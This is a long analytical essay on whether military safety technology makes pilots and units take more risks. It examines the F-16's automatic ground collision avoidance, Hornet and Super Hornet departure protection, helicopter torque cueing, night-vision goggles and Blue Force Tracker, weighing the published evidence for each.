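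The number of saves is a poor guide to behaviour, since it would rise if pilots flew more dangerously. A pilot might dive lower than he would have dared to without Auto GCAS, misjudge the pull-up and be rescued. The Air Force would record a save, even though the system had helped to cause the near-crash. The count gives no sign of a surge in near-disasters, but it is too small to support much of a conclusion. Lyons (2017), in *Trust in Automation Research*, put the total at four about two and a half years after the first installations, or about 1.6 a year. From 1992 to 2004 there were 2.6 ground collisions a year, though that figure covers all the Air Force's F-16s and not only the newer ones.

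A better test would compare ground collisions per flight hour before and after 2014, in aircraft with and without the system. The published tallies do not include these rates. Data on flying hours had earlier revived the programme. According to Shapiro, it had stalled because of accident data until Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed it in 2003. He found that the earlier study had not accounted for flying hours, collected them himself and showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot was incapacitated or reacted too slowly to avoid the ground, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

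A good accident rate would be weak evidence about pilots' behaviour, because the system is so effective that a squadron could fly a good deal more aggressively and still have an excellent safety record. Its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record. At that rate, if pilots flew as before, 2 of every 100 crashes would still happen. If they flew more aggressively and twice as many flights headed for the ground, 4 crashes would happen. The net reduction would be 96 crashes instead of 98, so the change in behaviour would offset only about 2% of the benefit. Pilots would have to get into fatal trouble 50 times as often as before to cancel the benefit entirely.

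The 98% figure describes how the system would have performed in accidents involving pilots who did not have it. Pilots who came to rely on it might get into situations that the designers never studied, where it works less well. It also protects only against collisions with the ground, so flying lower could lead to other losses, for instance from gunfire.

### A safety system sold as combat equipment

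Auto GCAS took 30 years to go from a research aircraft to the front line, partly because of money. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that combat systems were often funded ahead of safety systems. Some decision makers also believed that good pilots didn't crash, an attitude expressed in the phrase "CFIT weeds out the weak" (CFIT is controlled flight into terrain). One pilot told Jaros that many leaders had not thought the system worth the price when they could buy weapons or avionics instead.

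Advocates of Auto GCAS therefore presented it to decision makers and pilots as an improvement in both combat and safety. Their arguments on record rest on directly saving aircraft, although an opponent might take the combat claim as an admission that the Air Force expected its crews to fly more boldly. Robert Ungerman, who directed operations at the squadron that tested the system, told Fabara that every aircraft lost to a ground collision was one fewer for commanders to use in wartime. Mapes likewise spoke of combat capability "preserved", and calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 in replacement aircraft.

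The programme began as a way to cut accidents, but its advocates had to promise fighting strength to get it built. This shows that the people who pay for such equipment make little distinction between safety equipment and combat equipment. The promise is weak evidence about whether pilots fly more aggressively, since the advocates would have had the same reason to make it whether or not they expected pilots to change their habits.

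### What test pilots said

Before Auto GCAS entered service, Koltai and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with it. Three said that having the system would change the way they flew. One reported that he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because of it. Koltai and colleagues thought this was natural in a profession that trains people to use every tool to their advantage, and warned that pilots who believed the system would always save them might misuse it in combat.

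Lyons and colleagues repeated the warning a year later, writing that the mistaken belief could lead a pilot "to fly more aggressively or brazenly". This is a caution about what overtrust might cause, though readers may see it presented as a finding. The two papers come from the same project and draw on the same group of test pilots, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The pilots who said they would fly differently may have been compensating for a real gain in safety rather than overtrusting the system. When 11 of the test pilots marked their trust in the system on a graph against its actual capability, their trust tended to start well below the line where the two match and finish slightly below it, so by the end they generally trusted the system a little less than it deserved.

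Other pilots said that Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves. This is a reason to expect no change in how aggressively they fly, because the device wouldn't make pilots feel safer if they were already sure they would never hit the ground.

The sharpest disagreement was over two arrowheads, called chevrons, on the head-up display, the glass screen through which the pilot looks forward. The chevrons move in from the sides as the aircraft nears the point where the system takes over, and they meet when the recovery begins. They let a pilot see the takeover coming and pull up first. They also show continuously how much margin is left, more accurately than any pilot could judge by eye. Test pilots feared that others would use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground. Those who worked on developing the system typically wanted them off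 by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

The display lets pilots see a safety system that would otherwise be hidden and use it to guide their flying. It prevents no collisions by itself, but it is the part of the system most likely to change how pilots fly.

### What operational pilots said

Test pilots help to build a system, so they may like it more than other pilots do. Starting in 2015, researchers led by Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, visited air bases to track what ordinary F-16 pilots thought of the collision avoidance system. They interviewed 168 pilots in the first year, 131 in the second and 103 in the third, and also ran surveys.

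*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year's interviews. Pilots generally trusted the system about as much as they should. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that the chevrons had "the potential to change operational flight behavior". Because the study relied on interviews and did not track anybody's flying, it did not measure whether behavior actually changed. Pilots also said that an activation did not damage their reputation. This removes a possible restraint, because pilots who expected their squadron to mock them after an automatic rescue would have a reason to stay well clear of one.

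The surveys included more direct questions about aggression. Pilots rated their agreement with statements such as "Auto-GCAS allows me to fly lower to the ground", and Lyons compared their ratings with their trust in the system. The correlation was 0.14 in the first year and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. If overtrust were the main cause of aggressive flying, the correlation should have been stronger. But these correlations don't show how many pilots agreed with the statement, and a pilot may correctly believe that the system would allow him to fly lower and still observe the minimum height in his orders.

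Lyons also split the pilots at 500 flying hours to test how experience affected trust and aggressive flying, and found a significant difference between the groups. In the published comparison, he and his colleagues reported a greater potential for complacency among novices. This is again a questionnaire score, but it points to a difficulty for any future study. A pilot who has never flown an F-16 without Auto GCAS cannot change his behaviour in response to it. If he flies lower than the previous generation did, his own flight records will show no change, so researchers would have to compare him with pilots who were at the same stage before 2014.

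In the first year, some units flew with the system switched off. Videos of it rescuing an unconscious student were a major reason that opinions changed, and by the third year trust was very high and almost universal. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) reports that by then pilots had made the chevrons part of strafing (diving to fire guns at ground targets), both in training and on operations.

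This is the closest the evidence comes to documenting a change in how pilots fly, and the direction of the change is uncertain. Pilots may have been using the chevrons to press their attacks further, or equally to avoid an unwanted takeover. Early users complained that Auto GCAS interrupted strafing runs, and a former test pilot told Jaros that this happened to pilots who were slow and shallow or who came in steeply at more than 500 knots. Those who flew the prescribed pattern had no trouble. If so, the system may have made some pilots more disciplined, because it interrupted sloppy passes.

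In the same study, Lyons also gives activation rates of about 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 34% in the third. These appear to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, not the share of flights with one. That share would grow as pilots spent more time with the system, even if they flew exactly as before.

Outside the study, an anonymous pilot who had evaluated an early version of the system in 2002 told Jaros, "We could fly night low altitude." He may have meant that the system made such flights acceptable, which would widen the range of operations, or only that it did not interfere with them. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, a civilian pilot described flying more conservatively in aircraft that could not recover from a spin. This is the same adjustment in reverse, with less protection leading to more caution, and the pilot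 had no combat reason to make it. These remarks make it plausible that some F-16 pilots use some of the added safety margin to fly lower, but they don't show how many pilots do so or how much height they give up.

### How to measure the change

None of these studies compared the height, speed or dive angle at which pilots pulled up before and after they had Auto GCAS. Koltai and colleagues acknowledged that their interviews could not establish cause and effect, and proposed a simulator experiment. Some pilots would fly with the chevrons and others without, and researchers would check whether either group's altitude changed from its baseline. This would isolate the effect of the display. The results would be weaker evidence about combat, because pilots in a simulator are not being shot at and cannot die by hitting the ground.

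The Air Force introduced Auto GCAS in stages, which offers another way to study the question. Newer F-16s received it from 2014 as a software update, but older ones had analogue flight computers and needed new hardware, and Lockheed Martin did not expect them to get the system until 2020. For several years, some American pilots flew F-16s with the system and others flew them without it. If flight recordings from that period survive, analysts could check whether the margin pilots left at the bottom of a strafing run shrank after 2014 in the newer aircraft but not in the older ones. They would have to allow for differences between units, since the older aircraft mostly belonged to the National Guard and the Reserve.

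Such a study should look at turning as well as diving, because a pilot who knows that the aircraft will recover by itself if he loses consciousness may pull harder in a dogfight. The student in the 2016 rescue blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g at 17,000 feet, far above the heights that a study of low flying would examine. Foreign air forces could make the same measurements before they install the system. Israel's air force is one of them, as its F-16s will soon receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

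## Does flight envelope protection make a fighter safer, more lethal or both?

Flight envelope protection affects how a pilot handles the aircraft throughout a fight, whereas Auto GCAS takes over only when a crash is moments away. Envelope protection guards mainly against the dangers of a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pulling the nose up increases this angle, which increases lift up to a point. Beyond that point, the airflow separates from the wing, lift falls, and the tail surfaces become much less effective. If the aircraft also starts to sideslip, with its nose pointing to one side of its direction of travel, it may depart from controlled flight, which means it stops responding to the controls and can spin or tumble.

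Fighter pilots accept this danger because a high angle of attack lets them point the nose and weapons at an opponent while the aircraft is still travelling in another direction. In most modern fighters a computer sits between the stick and the control surfaces, so engineers can reduce the danger in software. A hard limiter holds the angle of attack below a set value however hard the pilot pulls. Departure-resistance software allows much higher angles and moves the control surfaces to stop sideslip from building up.

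### The F-16's hard limiter

The F-16 has a limiter because it can fall into a deep stall, in which it settles at a high angle of attack and the tail is too weak to push the nose down. The F-16A's limit is about 27.5 degrees, according to *Operational Lessons Learned from the F/A-18E/F Total Flight Control Systems Integration Process*, a US Navy paper by Hanley, Dunaway and Lawson from May 2000. They noted that the limiter restricts a pilot's tactical options, since a pilot already at the limit cannot raise the nose further to take a shot.

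Within that limit, however, F-16 pilots could fly harder than pilots of a less restricted aircraft. *Handling Qualities of Unstable Highly Augmented Aircraft*, a 1991 report from AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, compared the F-16 with the F-15. The F-15 is naturally stable, so its pilots had little fear of losing control, but they moved the stick tentatively because they could easily overstress the airframe. The F-16 limits g as well as angle of attack, and its pilots trusted the limiters enough to slam the stick to its stops. The F-16 therefore had a better reputation for carefree handling (flying without having to watch the limits), even though its aerodynamics were worse.

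AGARD also reported that F-16 pilots lost consciousness from high g more often than F-15 pilots did, although the F-15 could in theory build up g much faster. It gave no rates. It attributed the blackouts to the limiter in combination with the F-16's sidestick, which hardly moves, so a pilot can demand maximum g with a squeeze of the hand, perhaps without meaning to. The difference could also reflect risk compensation, if pilots who no longer feared for the airframe pulled harder than their bodies could stand. Under either explanation, the limiter protected the aircraft from one kind of accident but may have added to the blackouts that later made Auto GCAS necessary.

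A limit can also make a pilot quicker without making him bolder. AGARD's *Operational Agility* (1994) describes a simulator experiment in which Riley and Drajeske, of the McDonnell aircraft company, varied how fast a fighter could roll. Pilots had to bank from 45 degrees on one side to 45 degrees on the other and stop. The highest roll rates made the manoeuvre take longer because pilots could not stop the roll cleanly, even though in theory a higher rate always shortened it. Software could therefore withhold performance that a pilot can't control without making the fighter less effective in combat.

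Even so, AGARD found that pilots increasingly opposed absolute limits, because they wanted to be able to exceed them to avoid hitting the ground or to win a fight. Pilots of Russia's Su-27 and MiG-29 could override the angle-of-attack limiter, set at about 25 degrees, which made possible the "cobra" manoeuvre, where the aircraft rears up almost onto its tail. The designers of the French Rafale planned an "elastic stop" that a pilot could pull through in an emergency, at the risk of permanently bending the airframe.

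### Why the Navy lost so many Hornets

The F/A-18 Hornet, which entered service in 1983, has no angle-of-attack limiter. Its pilots learned to exploit this in slow, close dogfights by raising the nose so steeply that opponents became frightened and made mistakes. But according to Hanley and colleagues, out-of-control flight directly caused about 20% of all losses of older Hornets, including three in the nine months before they wrote.

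Most of these crashes involved the falling leaf, in which the aircraft rolls and yaws from side to side as it drops. Mitchell (2004), a Navy test pilot, attributed 18 of 20 out-of-control losses to it in the master's thesis *F/A-18A-D Flight Control Computer OFP Versions 10.6.1 and 10.7*. Each swing takes four to six seconds, and the angle of attack varies between about −10 and 70 degrees. The rolling and yawing push the nose up more strongly than the tail can push it down, so the motion sustains itself. Aircraft typically lose 12,000 feet in an episode, and some have lost 24,000.

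To fly safely, a Hornet pilot had to keep track of the weapons on each wing, the airspeed, the angle of attack, the sideslip and the rate of yaw, all while fighting. In most aircraft, wind noise, shaking and sluggish controls warn the pilot that the limit is near, but Mitchell found these signs much subtler in the Hornet. Its flight computer made it so pleasant to fly that unwary pilots attempted manoeuvres it could not complete. The software had encouraged pilots to trust the aircraft too much by weakening the warnings without removing the danger.

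Mitchell had experienced this himself. In 1998, with more than 2,000 hours in military aircraft but fewer than 12 in the Hornet, he tried a combat turn called the pirouette. The aircraft stopped responding at 22,800 feet, and sideways forces threw him about the cockpit so violently that he could not hold the stick still. He pulled out of the dive at 8,000 feet.

### How the Super Hornet resists departure

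The F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, a larger development of the Hornet, has no angle-of-attack limiter either. Its computer corrects sideslip instead. A much simplified equation for an aircraft's side-to-side motion is β″ + cβ′ + kβ = 0, where β is the sideslip angle, k measures how strongly the aircraft straightens itself, and c measures how quickly the swinging dies away. In a falling leaf, c is close to zero, so the swinging continues. The Super Hornet's computer moves the ailerons and horizontal tail in proportion to both the sideslip, which in effect raises k, and its rate of change, which in effect raises c.

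Hanley and colleagues reported that this feedback essentially eliminated the falling leaf. They also partly credited the airframe, because software cannot create control power that the surfaces lack. The engineers enlarged the horizontal tail by 36% and added spoilers that help push the nose down. The Super Hornet is safer partly because it is a more capable aircraft, so it is hard to say how much of its fighting advantage comes from protection alone.

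As an immediate result, the Navy permitted a wider set of manoeuvres. It cleared the Super Hornet for unrestricted manoeuvring with any external load whose imbalance between the wings was below 8,000 foot-pounds, equivalent to an unbalanced 1,000-pound bomb eight feet from the centreline. Between 8,000 and 12,000 foot-pounds, pilots could still manoeuvre freely up to the angle of attack that gives the most lift. This matters because crews often drop expensive weapons one at a time and then have to fly, and perhaps fight, in a lopsided aircraft.

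In the operational evaluation, 15 pilots flew the Super Hornet for 1,233 hours and lost control once, and the aircraft recovered almost immediately. Pilots with less than ten hours in the aircraft could use full stick and full rudder at any speed or angle of attack without fear of losing control. Their training included a demonstration flight in which they deliberately mishandled the aircraft. After that, they confidently flew to limits that opposing pilots did not expect. The demonstration met one of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, that people notice the safety measure. Without the demonstration, pilots would have noticed the hidden system only slowly.

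The Super Hornet's one departure in 1,233 hours of evaluation is a much higher rate than the one reported for older Hornets. Mitchell's figures for fiscal year 2003 show 11 reported out-of-control events among older Hornets in about 255,000 hours, or one in roughly 23,000. The comparison is unfair to the Super Hornet because its evaluators were trying to make it lose control, and squadron pilots may not report every brief loss of control. But it shows that the evaluation cannot establish an accident rate for ordinary service. Better evidence of safety is that the aircraft almost always stayed under control when pilots deliberately misused the controls.

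Hanley and colleagues were just as positive about combat. They wrote that a Super Hornet pilot could commit to a full pull at maximum angle of attack before the pilot of any other current fighter could or would, and usually fired first. They give no win and loss figures from the mock fights, and one of the three authors, Dunaway, led the operational test team. The advantage also applies to only a small part of a fighter's work. Pilots avoid close dogfights when they can, and Hanley and colleagues suggest an aircraft might spend two minutes of a two-hour mission in this part of the envelope.

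### The pirouette and other surprises

The first version of the Super Hornet's protection stopped pilots from using a manoeuvre called the pirouette. In a pirouette, the pilot points the nose high, lets the speed fall, and then swings round through 180 degrees to finish with the nose low, ideally pointing at the opponent. In the older Hornet this was a controlled departure, because the pilot let yaw and sideslip build up beyond safe values and relied on the aircraft to pick up speed as the nose dropped. The Super Hornet's software suppressed that yaw and sideslip. Early operational testers called the loss of yaw at high angles of attack a major limitation in air combat.

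The engineers restored the pirouette without removing the protection. If the pilot pushes the stick and the rudder pedal in the same direction at low speed and high angle of attack, the computer now allows sideslip that speeds up the turn. A timer-like filter stops allowing it after about the time a pirouette takes. According to Hanley and colleagues, the change did not reduce departure resistance, and the new pirouette was better than the old one. Super Hornet pilots could steer throughout the turn and break off to aim the gun, whereas Hornet pilots were "along for the ride" once it began.

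Testers then used the change for more than the engineers had designed it to do. A pilot who held the pirouette controls for two or three seconds in level flight could turn the aircraft 40 to 60 degrees at less than 150 knots, recover, and do it again.

A more dangerous surprise came at negative angles of attack, where the air meets the wing from above. Wind-tunnel tests had shown that the two-seat Super Hornet was unstable in yaw at about −20 degrees, but the engineers thought this unimportant because they saw no clear reason to manoeuvre hard there. In flight testing, the aircraft went violently out of control in this region and entered an inverted spin. The engineers fixed the problem with stronger sideslip feedback. Hanley and colleagues concluded that when pilots receive expanded capabilities, "they will find a way to make it tactically useful".

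This is the clearest statement in the Navy's account that users will go beyond what designers expect. Some Hornet pilots had already learned to time their stick and pedal movements to get larger control deflections than the designers had thought possible. This made the aircraft turn faster but sometimes made it depart from controlled flight. The Super Hornet's software prevents this by cancelling opposed inputs and capping combined ones. A safety system may therefore have to cover parts of the flight envelope that pilots have not yet found a reason to use.

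Hanley and colleagues also concluded that making a fighter impossible to mishandle will probably reduce its tactical value. They argued that at some point the pilot has to judge how to use the edge of the envelope.

### New software for the older Hornets

In 1990 McDonnell Douglas proposed adding sideslip feedback to the older Hornets. Navy engineers liked the idea, but many Hornet aircrew resisted it because they expected to lose roll performance and manoeuvrability at high angles of attack. The Navy withheld support in 1993 and put its money into the Super Hornet. Falling-leaf crashes continued despite new recovery procedures and a training flight that demonstrated departures from controlled flight, and there were eight between 1999 and Mitchell's thesis. Mitchell forecast that the Navy would lose ten more aircraft, at $40 million each, if it did nothing.

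Version 10.7 of the software, which fixed the problem, borrowed heavily from the Super Hornet. The older aircraft had no sideslip sensor, and its angle-of-attack probes were accurate only up to 35 degrees, so the software had to estimate both from other measurements. In 2002 and 2003 a test squadron flew 68 flights, which included 48 spins and 63 tailslides (climbs to zero airspeed, after which the aircraft falls backwards). None of them led to a sustained falling leaf.

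The tests did expose a conflict between two safety features. During violent motion, the stick's own weight made it swing sideways, and the computer treated this as a pilot's command to start the automatic spin recovery. The recovery mode switched off the sideslip feedback just when the aircraft needed it. The engineers raised the stick movement needed to trigger the mode from about 0.3 to 0.75 inches.

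Version 10.7 improved the Hornet's performance, which pilots had feared it would reduce. At an angle of attack of 40 degrees, the older Hornet could barely roll. With the new software it rolled predictably at 15 to 25 degrees per second, and it had a built-in pirouette function. Mitchell, who flew it, called the manoeuvrability "eye-watering". The flight tests cost just under $4 million, a tenth of the price of one Hornet, and the software made the aircraft both less likely to be lost and better in a dogfight.

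Mitchell also predicted risk compensation, saying that pilots might overestimate the software, "push the aircraft even harder" or disregard training rules to win. A departure at low altitude would still destroy the aircraft, because even a quick recovery needs height. His prediction about pilots came before the squadrons had flown the new software for long, and he said that only more service flying could show how well it suppressed the falling leaf.

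### How much more of the envelope do pilots use?

Neither Navy source reports how often squadron pilots flew at high angles of attack before and after they had protection. To detect whether pilots fly harder with protection, researchers need to measure how much of the aircraft's performance they leave unused. Padfield, Lappos and Hodgkinson proposed an "agility factor" to quantify this margin. Helicopter research has come closest to measuring directly how pilots respond to protection.

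A helicopter's gearbox can take only so much torque, or twisting force, and pilots normally watch a gauge to avoid exceeding the limit. Müllhäuser (2025), in *Haptic Torque-Protection für Hubschrauber*, tested a control lever that pushes back when the torque reaches the limit, though a pilot can still pull through the resistance. In his first study, four pilots flew a take-off for escaping fog in a simulator, and one of them also flew it in a real helicopter. Müllhäuser added up how far the torque was below the limit over time, so holding it five percentage points below for ten seconds scored 50. He scored torque above the limit in the same way.

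| Pilot | Unused power, without → with the cue | Power over the limit, without → with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| A, simulator | 140 → 71 | 3.5 → 1.9 |
| B, simulator | 241 → 67 | 0 → 3.1 |
| B, real helicopter | 186 → 82 | 1.4 → 0 |
| C, simulator | 159 → 151 | 15.1 → 18.2 |
| D, simulator | 257 → 115 | 0 → 0.2 |

Unused power fell in all five comparisons, by about half overall. Power over the limit fell in two and rose in three, but stayed within what the helicopter could tolerate. The device was meant partly to prevent excessive power, but it most clearly helped pilots use more of the power they were allowed. In a second manoeuvre, a vertical escape from blowing snow or dust, unused power fell in four of five comparisons and power over the limit fell in three.

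These figures show what pilots could do with protection, not what they would choose to do. Müllhäuser had told them to use the maximum permitted power, so the fog take-off does not show how much risk they would choose to take. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because they flew every manoeuvre without the cue first, although they could repeat each one until they expected to do no better. In a later study, the cue led pilots to look less at the instruments and more at the world outside.

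A larger American trial, reported in Whalley, Hindson and Thiers's *A Comparison of Active Sidestick and Conventional Inceptors*, found a clearer safety gain. Nine pilots flew more than 1,600 runs in a simulated Black Hawk helicopter. With force cues in the stick, they exceeded the limits less often and by less, and they rated the aircraft easier to handle. Whalley and colleagues wanted both to make helicopters safer and to use their full potential. They pointed out that when pilots cannot sense a limit, the rules have to keep them well away from it. Better cues could therefore persuade the authorities to relax the rules.

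In *Carefree Maneuvering via Tactile Cueing Flight Demonstrations*, Kashawlic, Enns and colleagues (2016) reported that safety, workload and mission productivity all improved significantly in flight tests on three military helicopters, from the small H-6 to the heavy MH-47G.

### A wider envelope by design

Protection made these aircraft both safer and more useful in combat, at least in testing, and much of the gain in combat usefulness was deliberate. Hanley and colleagues wrote that the Super Hornet engineers' first goal was flight safety, and that they then sought to expand what pilots could do as far as the design allowed. They described carefree manoeuvring as only a "goal", because an aircraft developed from an existing one leaves less room for change. But the programme had also set out to make the aircraft more manoeuvrable so that it would survive in combat. Naval aviators typically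 answered "we'll take as much as you can give us!" when the engineers asked how much extra control they wanted.

European programmes stated the aim more openly. AGARD's 1991 report says that the designers of the Eurofighter and its experimental forerunner intended pilots to exploit the aircraft's performance "to the absolute maximum without requiring exceptional skill". The French spoke of "piloting on limits". By 1994 AGARD had included safety in its definition of agility, reasoning that a pilot who doesn't have to worry about the aircraft's limits can concentrate on fighting.

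Regulators did not want drivers to respond to safety standards as Peltzman described, but the Navy wanted its pilots to fly the Super Hornet harder. Counting all of that harder flying as an offset to the safety gain would therefore be misleading. Harder flying is also not necessarily riskier, since pulling to 50 degrees angle of attack in a Super Hornet may be safer than pulling to 35 in an old Hornet. Strictly, risk compensation begins when pilots go beyond what the service has cleared or trained them to do. The early excursions to negative angles of attack come close to this, and so would the low-altitude dogfighting that Mitchell feared.

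## Did other military safety equipment raise risk-taking or tempo?

A pilot usually decides alone to take a fighter past its cleared limits, but the officers who plan an operation make many of the choices about how to use equipment that serves a whole unit, such as night-vision goggles or a digital map of friendly vehicles. The evidence on such equipment is less exact than a flight test because a force at war changes its training, tactics and missions at the same time. But it comes from real operations, where the motive to take more risks or move faster is strongest.

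### Night vision in helicopters

Night-vision goggles amplify faint light so helicopter crews can see the ground and obstacles in the dark. They can make existing night flights safer, but the US Army also used them to begin new ones. In its early deployments to Afghanistan, the Army avoided flying at night through unfamiliar mountains, but it came to prefer such flights once its night-vision equipment, training and tactics had improved, according to Marine Corps Times' *Some rare good news for military aviation* (2018). This is a large-scale adoption effect. The number of Army aviation accidents held roughly steady from 2013 to 2017 while the other services' accidents rose, so the Army seems to have managed the added danger well.

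Accident rates are harder to interpret. Chris W. Johnson, who analysed military accidents involving night-vision equipment, cites US Army figures for serious helicopter incidents per 100,000 flying hours. The rate was 7.7 in daylight, 9.3 at night without vision aids and 15.8 at night with them. Crews probably used the aids on the darkest and lowest flights, which they might not have attempted otherwise, so these figures don't show that the aids made night flying 70% more dangerous. The rate for all night flying was 13.9, which implies that crews used vision aids for about 70% of their night hours.

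Adopting vision aids can increase accidents without anyone becoming bolder. At the Army's rates, a force that flew only in daylight would have about 21% more serious incidents if it moved a fifth of its hours to night flying with these aids. Johnson also found that people often become overconfident about their ability to use the equipment. Better training could reduce this overtrust.

Commanders can also restrict operations again when equipment proves unsafe. *Lessons of the Gulf War* (Rochlin and Demchak, 1991) describes how they did this with American helicopters sent to Saudi Arabia in 1990. The crews had learned to fly very close to the ground to surprise an enemy, and at night they needed night-vision goggles to do it. Over flat desert the goggles distorted what pilots saw, and some crashed. The helicopters then stopped flying at night or at low level until specialists had worked out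 new procedures and the pilots had practised them. The coalition had six months before the fighting began. If Iraq had attacked sooner, commanders would have had to choose between accepting more crashes and limiting night flights.

Civilian authorities considered a permanent restriction on night vision goggles. *Night Vision Goggles May Be in Your Future* (Morrow, 1991) reports on a year-long study that preceded flight tests by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The study concluded that goggles could benefit properly trained civil helicopter pilots who used them only en route, which would exclude the low flying that armies wanted them for.

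The Army's rate of Class A accidents, the most serious category, fell by only about a seventh in 22 years. The U.S. Army (2004) testified that the rate was 1.77 per 100,000 flying hours in 1993, and the magazine Army Aviation gives a rate of 1.52 for fiscal year 2015, when six of the 13 accidents involved crews using night-vision devices. The Army may have offset much of its safety gain by flying harder missions, but the two figures come from different compilations and neither separates easy flights from hard ones. In its testimony, the Army did identify tempo as a cause of accidents. Rates had been falling for a decade, but accidents rose from September 2002 as the Army flew more and deployed around the world, and worse equipment is very unlikely to explain the rise.

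### Knowing whom not to shoot

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. Congress then asked for the study that became the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), which describes the fear of friendly fire as a constraint on tactics and manoeuvre. For example, Rochlin and Demchak report that in the few cases in 1991 where tanks became entangled in close fighting, ground troops had to do without air support because aircraft might have hit both sides.

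The same fear makes tank crews wait before firing. Army Major Bill McKean, who managed a Pentagon programme on identification, said in DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999) that American weapons could kill at a greater range than crews could tell friend from foe. A crew that waited until it was sure gave up its advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gun reaches 3,000 metres but its crew can identify a vehicle only at 1,500. If an enemy tank approaches at 10 metres per second, the crew has to hold its fire for two and a half minutes while the enemy may be aiming at it. A device that identified vehicles at 3,000 metres would remove the wait, without any added danger to the crew's own side if it worked perfectly. But if it sometimes failed to recognise a friend, the crew would fire on some friendly vehicles at ranges where it had previously held its fire.

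The Army developed such a device for its vehicles and tested it successfully, but did not put it into general use. StrategyPage (2013), a military commentary site, attributes this to fears that the device would fail in combat and that having it would make tank crews and pilots fire less cautiously. If true, this would be a case of a force withholding safety equipment from its own troops to prevent risk compensation. But StrategyPage gives no source, and it also mentions a simpler reason, that there had been fewer friendly-fire incidents than expected.

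The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, treated identification devices as tools for the field commander, who sets the rules of engagement to suit the situation. A commander who trusts the devices can allow fire at longer range, or keep the old rules and have fewer mistakes. Trials on a test range can't predict which the commander will choose.

### Blue Force Tracker in Iraq

American and British forces used a system called Blue Force Tracker when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Each equipped vehicle found its position by satellite and reported it every five minutes, or whenever it had moved 800 metres. Every user saw these positions on a digital map and could send text messages and orders far beyond the range of ordinary radios.

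The tracker could show a commander that friendly troops were nearby, but a gunner could not rely on it to decide whether to shoot. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres per hour covers 800 metres in 72 seconds, so its symbol could be that far out of place, and vehicles without the system didn't appear at all. The communications association AFCEA also distinguished tracking from true identification, and it published an early report that no unit with the tracker had been involved in a friendly-fire incident.

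The Office of Force Transformation's *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) compares how the two allies used the system. Researchers held about 50 interviews, 29 of which followed a fixed set of questions.

| | American forces | British forces |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | About 150 in the 3rd Infantry Division | 47 among 34,000 troops |
| Distances | Some units up to 200 km ahead of division headquarters | Operations over about 70 km |
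| Training | Longer, with a briefing for company commanders | As little as an hour or two |
| Orders from above | Use compulsory in the 3rd Infantry Division | Little direction |
| Messages | Main way of sending short orders on the offensive | Only in an emergency |
| Average share of the improvement from new equipment that users credited to the tracker | 58% (8 answers) | 12% (21 answers) |

The Office of Force Transformation concluded that the Americans could not have advanced as fast without the tracker. One cavalry commander said his unit normally operated 10 to 20 kilometres ahead of division headquarters, but in Iraq it was 40 to 200 kilometres ahead. Most radios did not work at those distances, but the tracker let dispersed units receive orders and see one another's positions while they kept moving.

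Much of this gain came from better communication, which would have sped up the advance even without the danger of friendly fire. Risk compensation probably explains a smaller part, since units that could see their neighbours had less reason to halt and confirm where everyone was. A British company commander, for instance, used the map to find a gap in the traffic on a crowded supply route and led about 20 armoured vehicles through it. His company took its objective 12 hours before the rest of the battlegroup took theirs.

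But the map also led one force to stop. An American brigade was to secure a bridge over the Euphrates so that a second brigade, supposedly four hours behind, could break out. The two were out of radio contact, but the map showed that parts of the second brigade were as much as 18 hours behind, so the leading brigade took up a hasty defence and waited. Without the map, it might have attacked on schedule and held the far bank alone.

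The British mostly kept using paper maps and radios. Their units operated close enough together to stay in radio range, and they had few tracker sets and almost no time to learn them. They used the trackers mainly to confirm positions they had heard by radio. An American Marine unit that received a single set abandoned it. These cases count against any claim that forces automatically exploit new equipment, although the British and the Marines also gave up much of the trackers' safety benefit.

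The comparison is suggestive but weak because only eight Americans answered the question about improvement, the researchers compared the invasion with earlier exercises, and the office that paid for the work was promoting networked warfare. Nobody measured how fast an equivalent unit would have moved without the tracker.

It is also unclear how much the tracker reduced friendly fire. AFCEA's early report of no incidents among equipped units is encouraging, but that result cannot be credited to the tracker alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* reports that the forces in Iraq also used radar beacons, thermal panels on vehicles and reflective tape on helmets. It adds that the Air Force made better communications and information from tracking systems one of its top priorities, which suggests that the Air Force did not consider the problem solved.

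A later Army report, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), found that friendly-fire incidents rose from 2004 to 2007. Experts in the report blamed high tempo and reliance on technology, but this was speculation, and the Army counted only 55 incidents between September 2001 and March 2008.

### The law of stretched systems

Researchers who study how people work with complex machines call this pattern the law of stretched systems. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, writes in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002) that every system operates at its capacity, and that people soon use any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". He credits the idea to earlier researchers, including Jens Rasmussen. Woods attributes the stretching to pressure for performance and efficiency, and argues that designers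 are wrong to expect a new machine to take over one task and leave everything else unchanged.

The law covers more than risk compensation. A hospital that buys a faster scanner and books more patients is stretching its system, whether or not anyone is in more danger. The law also doesn't specify how much of an improvement people will use up, so it cannot be used to predict whether accidents will rise or fall.

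Woods illustrates the pattern with a passage about the Gulf War by the military analysts Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. They wrote that designers meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' work, but that leaders used nearly every such advance to make people do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods replaced the military terms with general ones so that the passage could also describe a hospital or an air traffic control centre.

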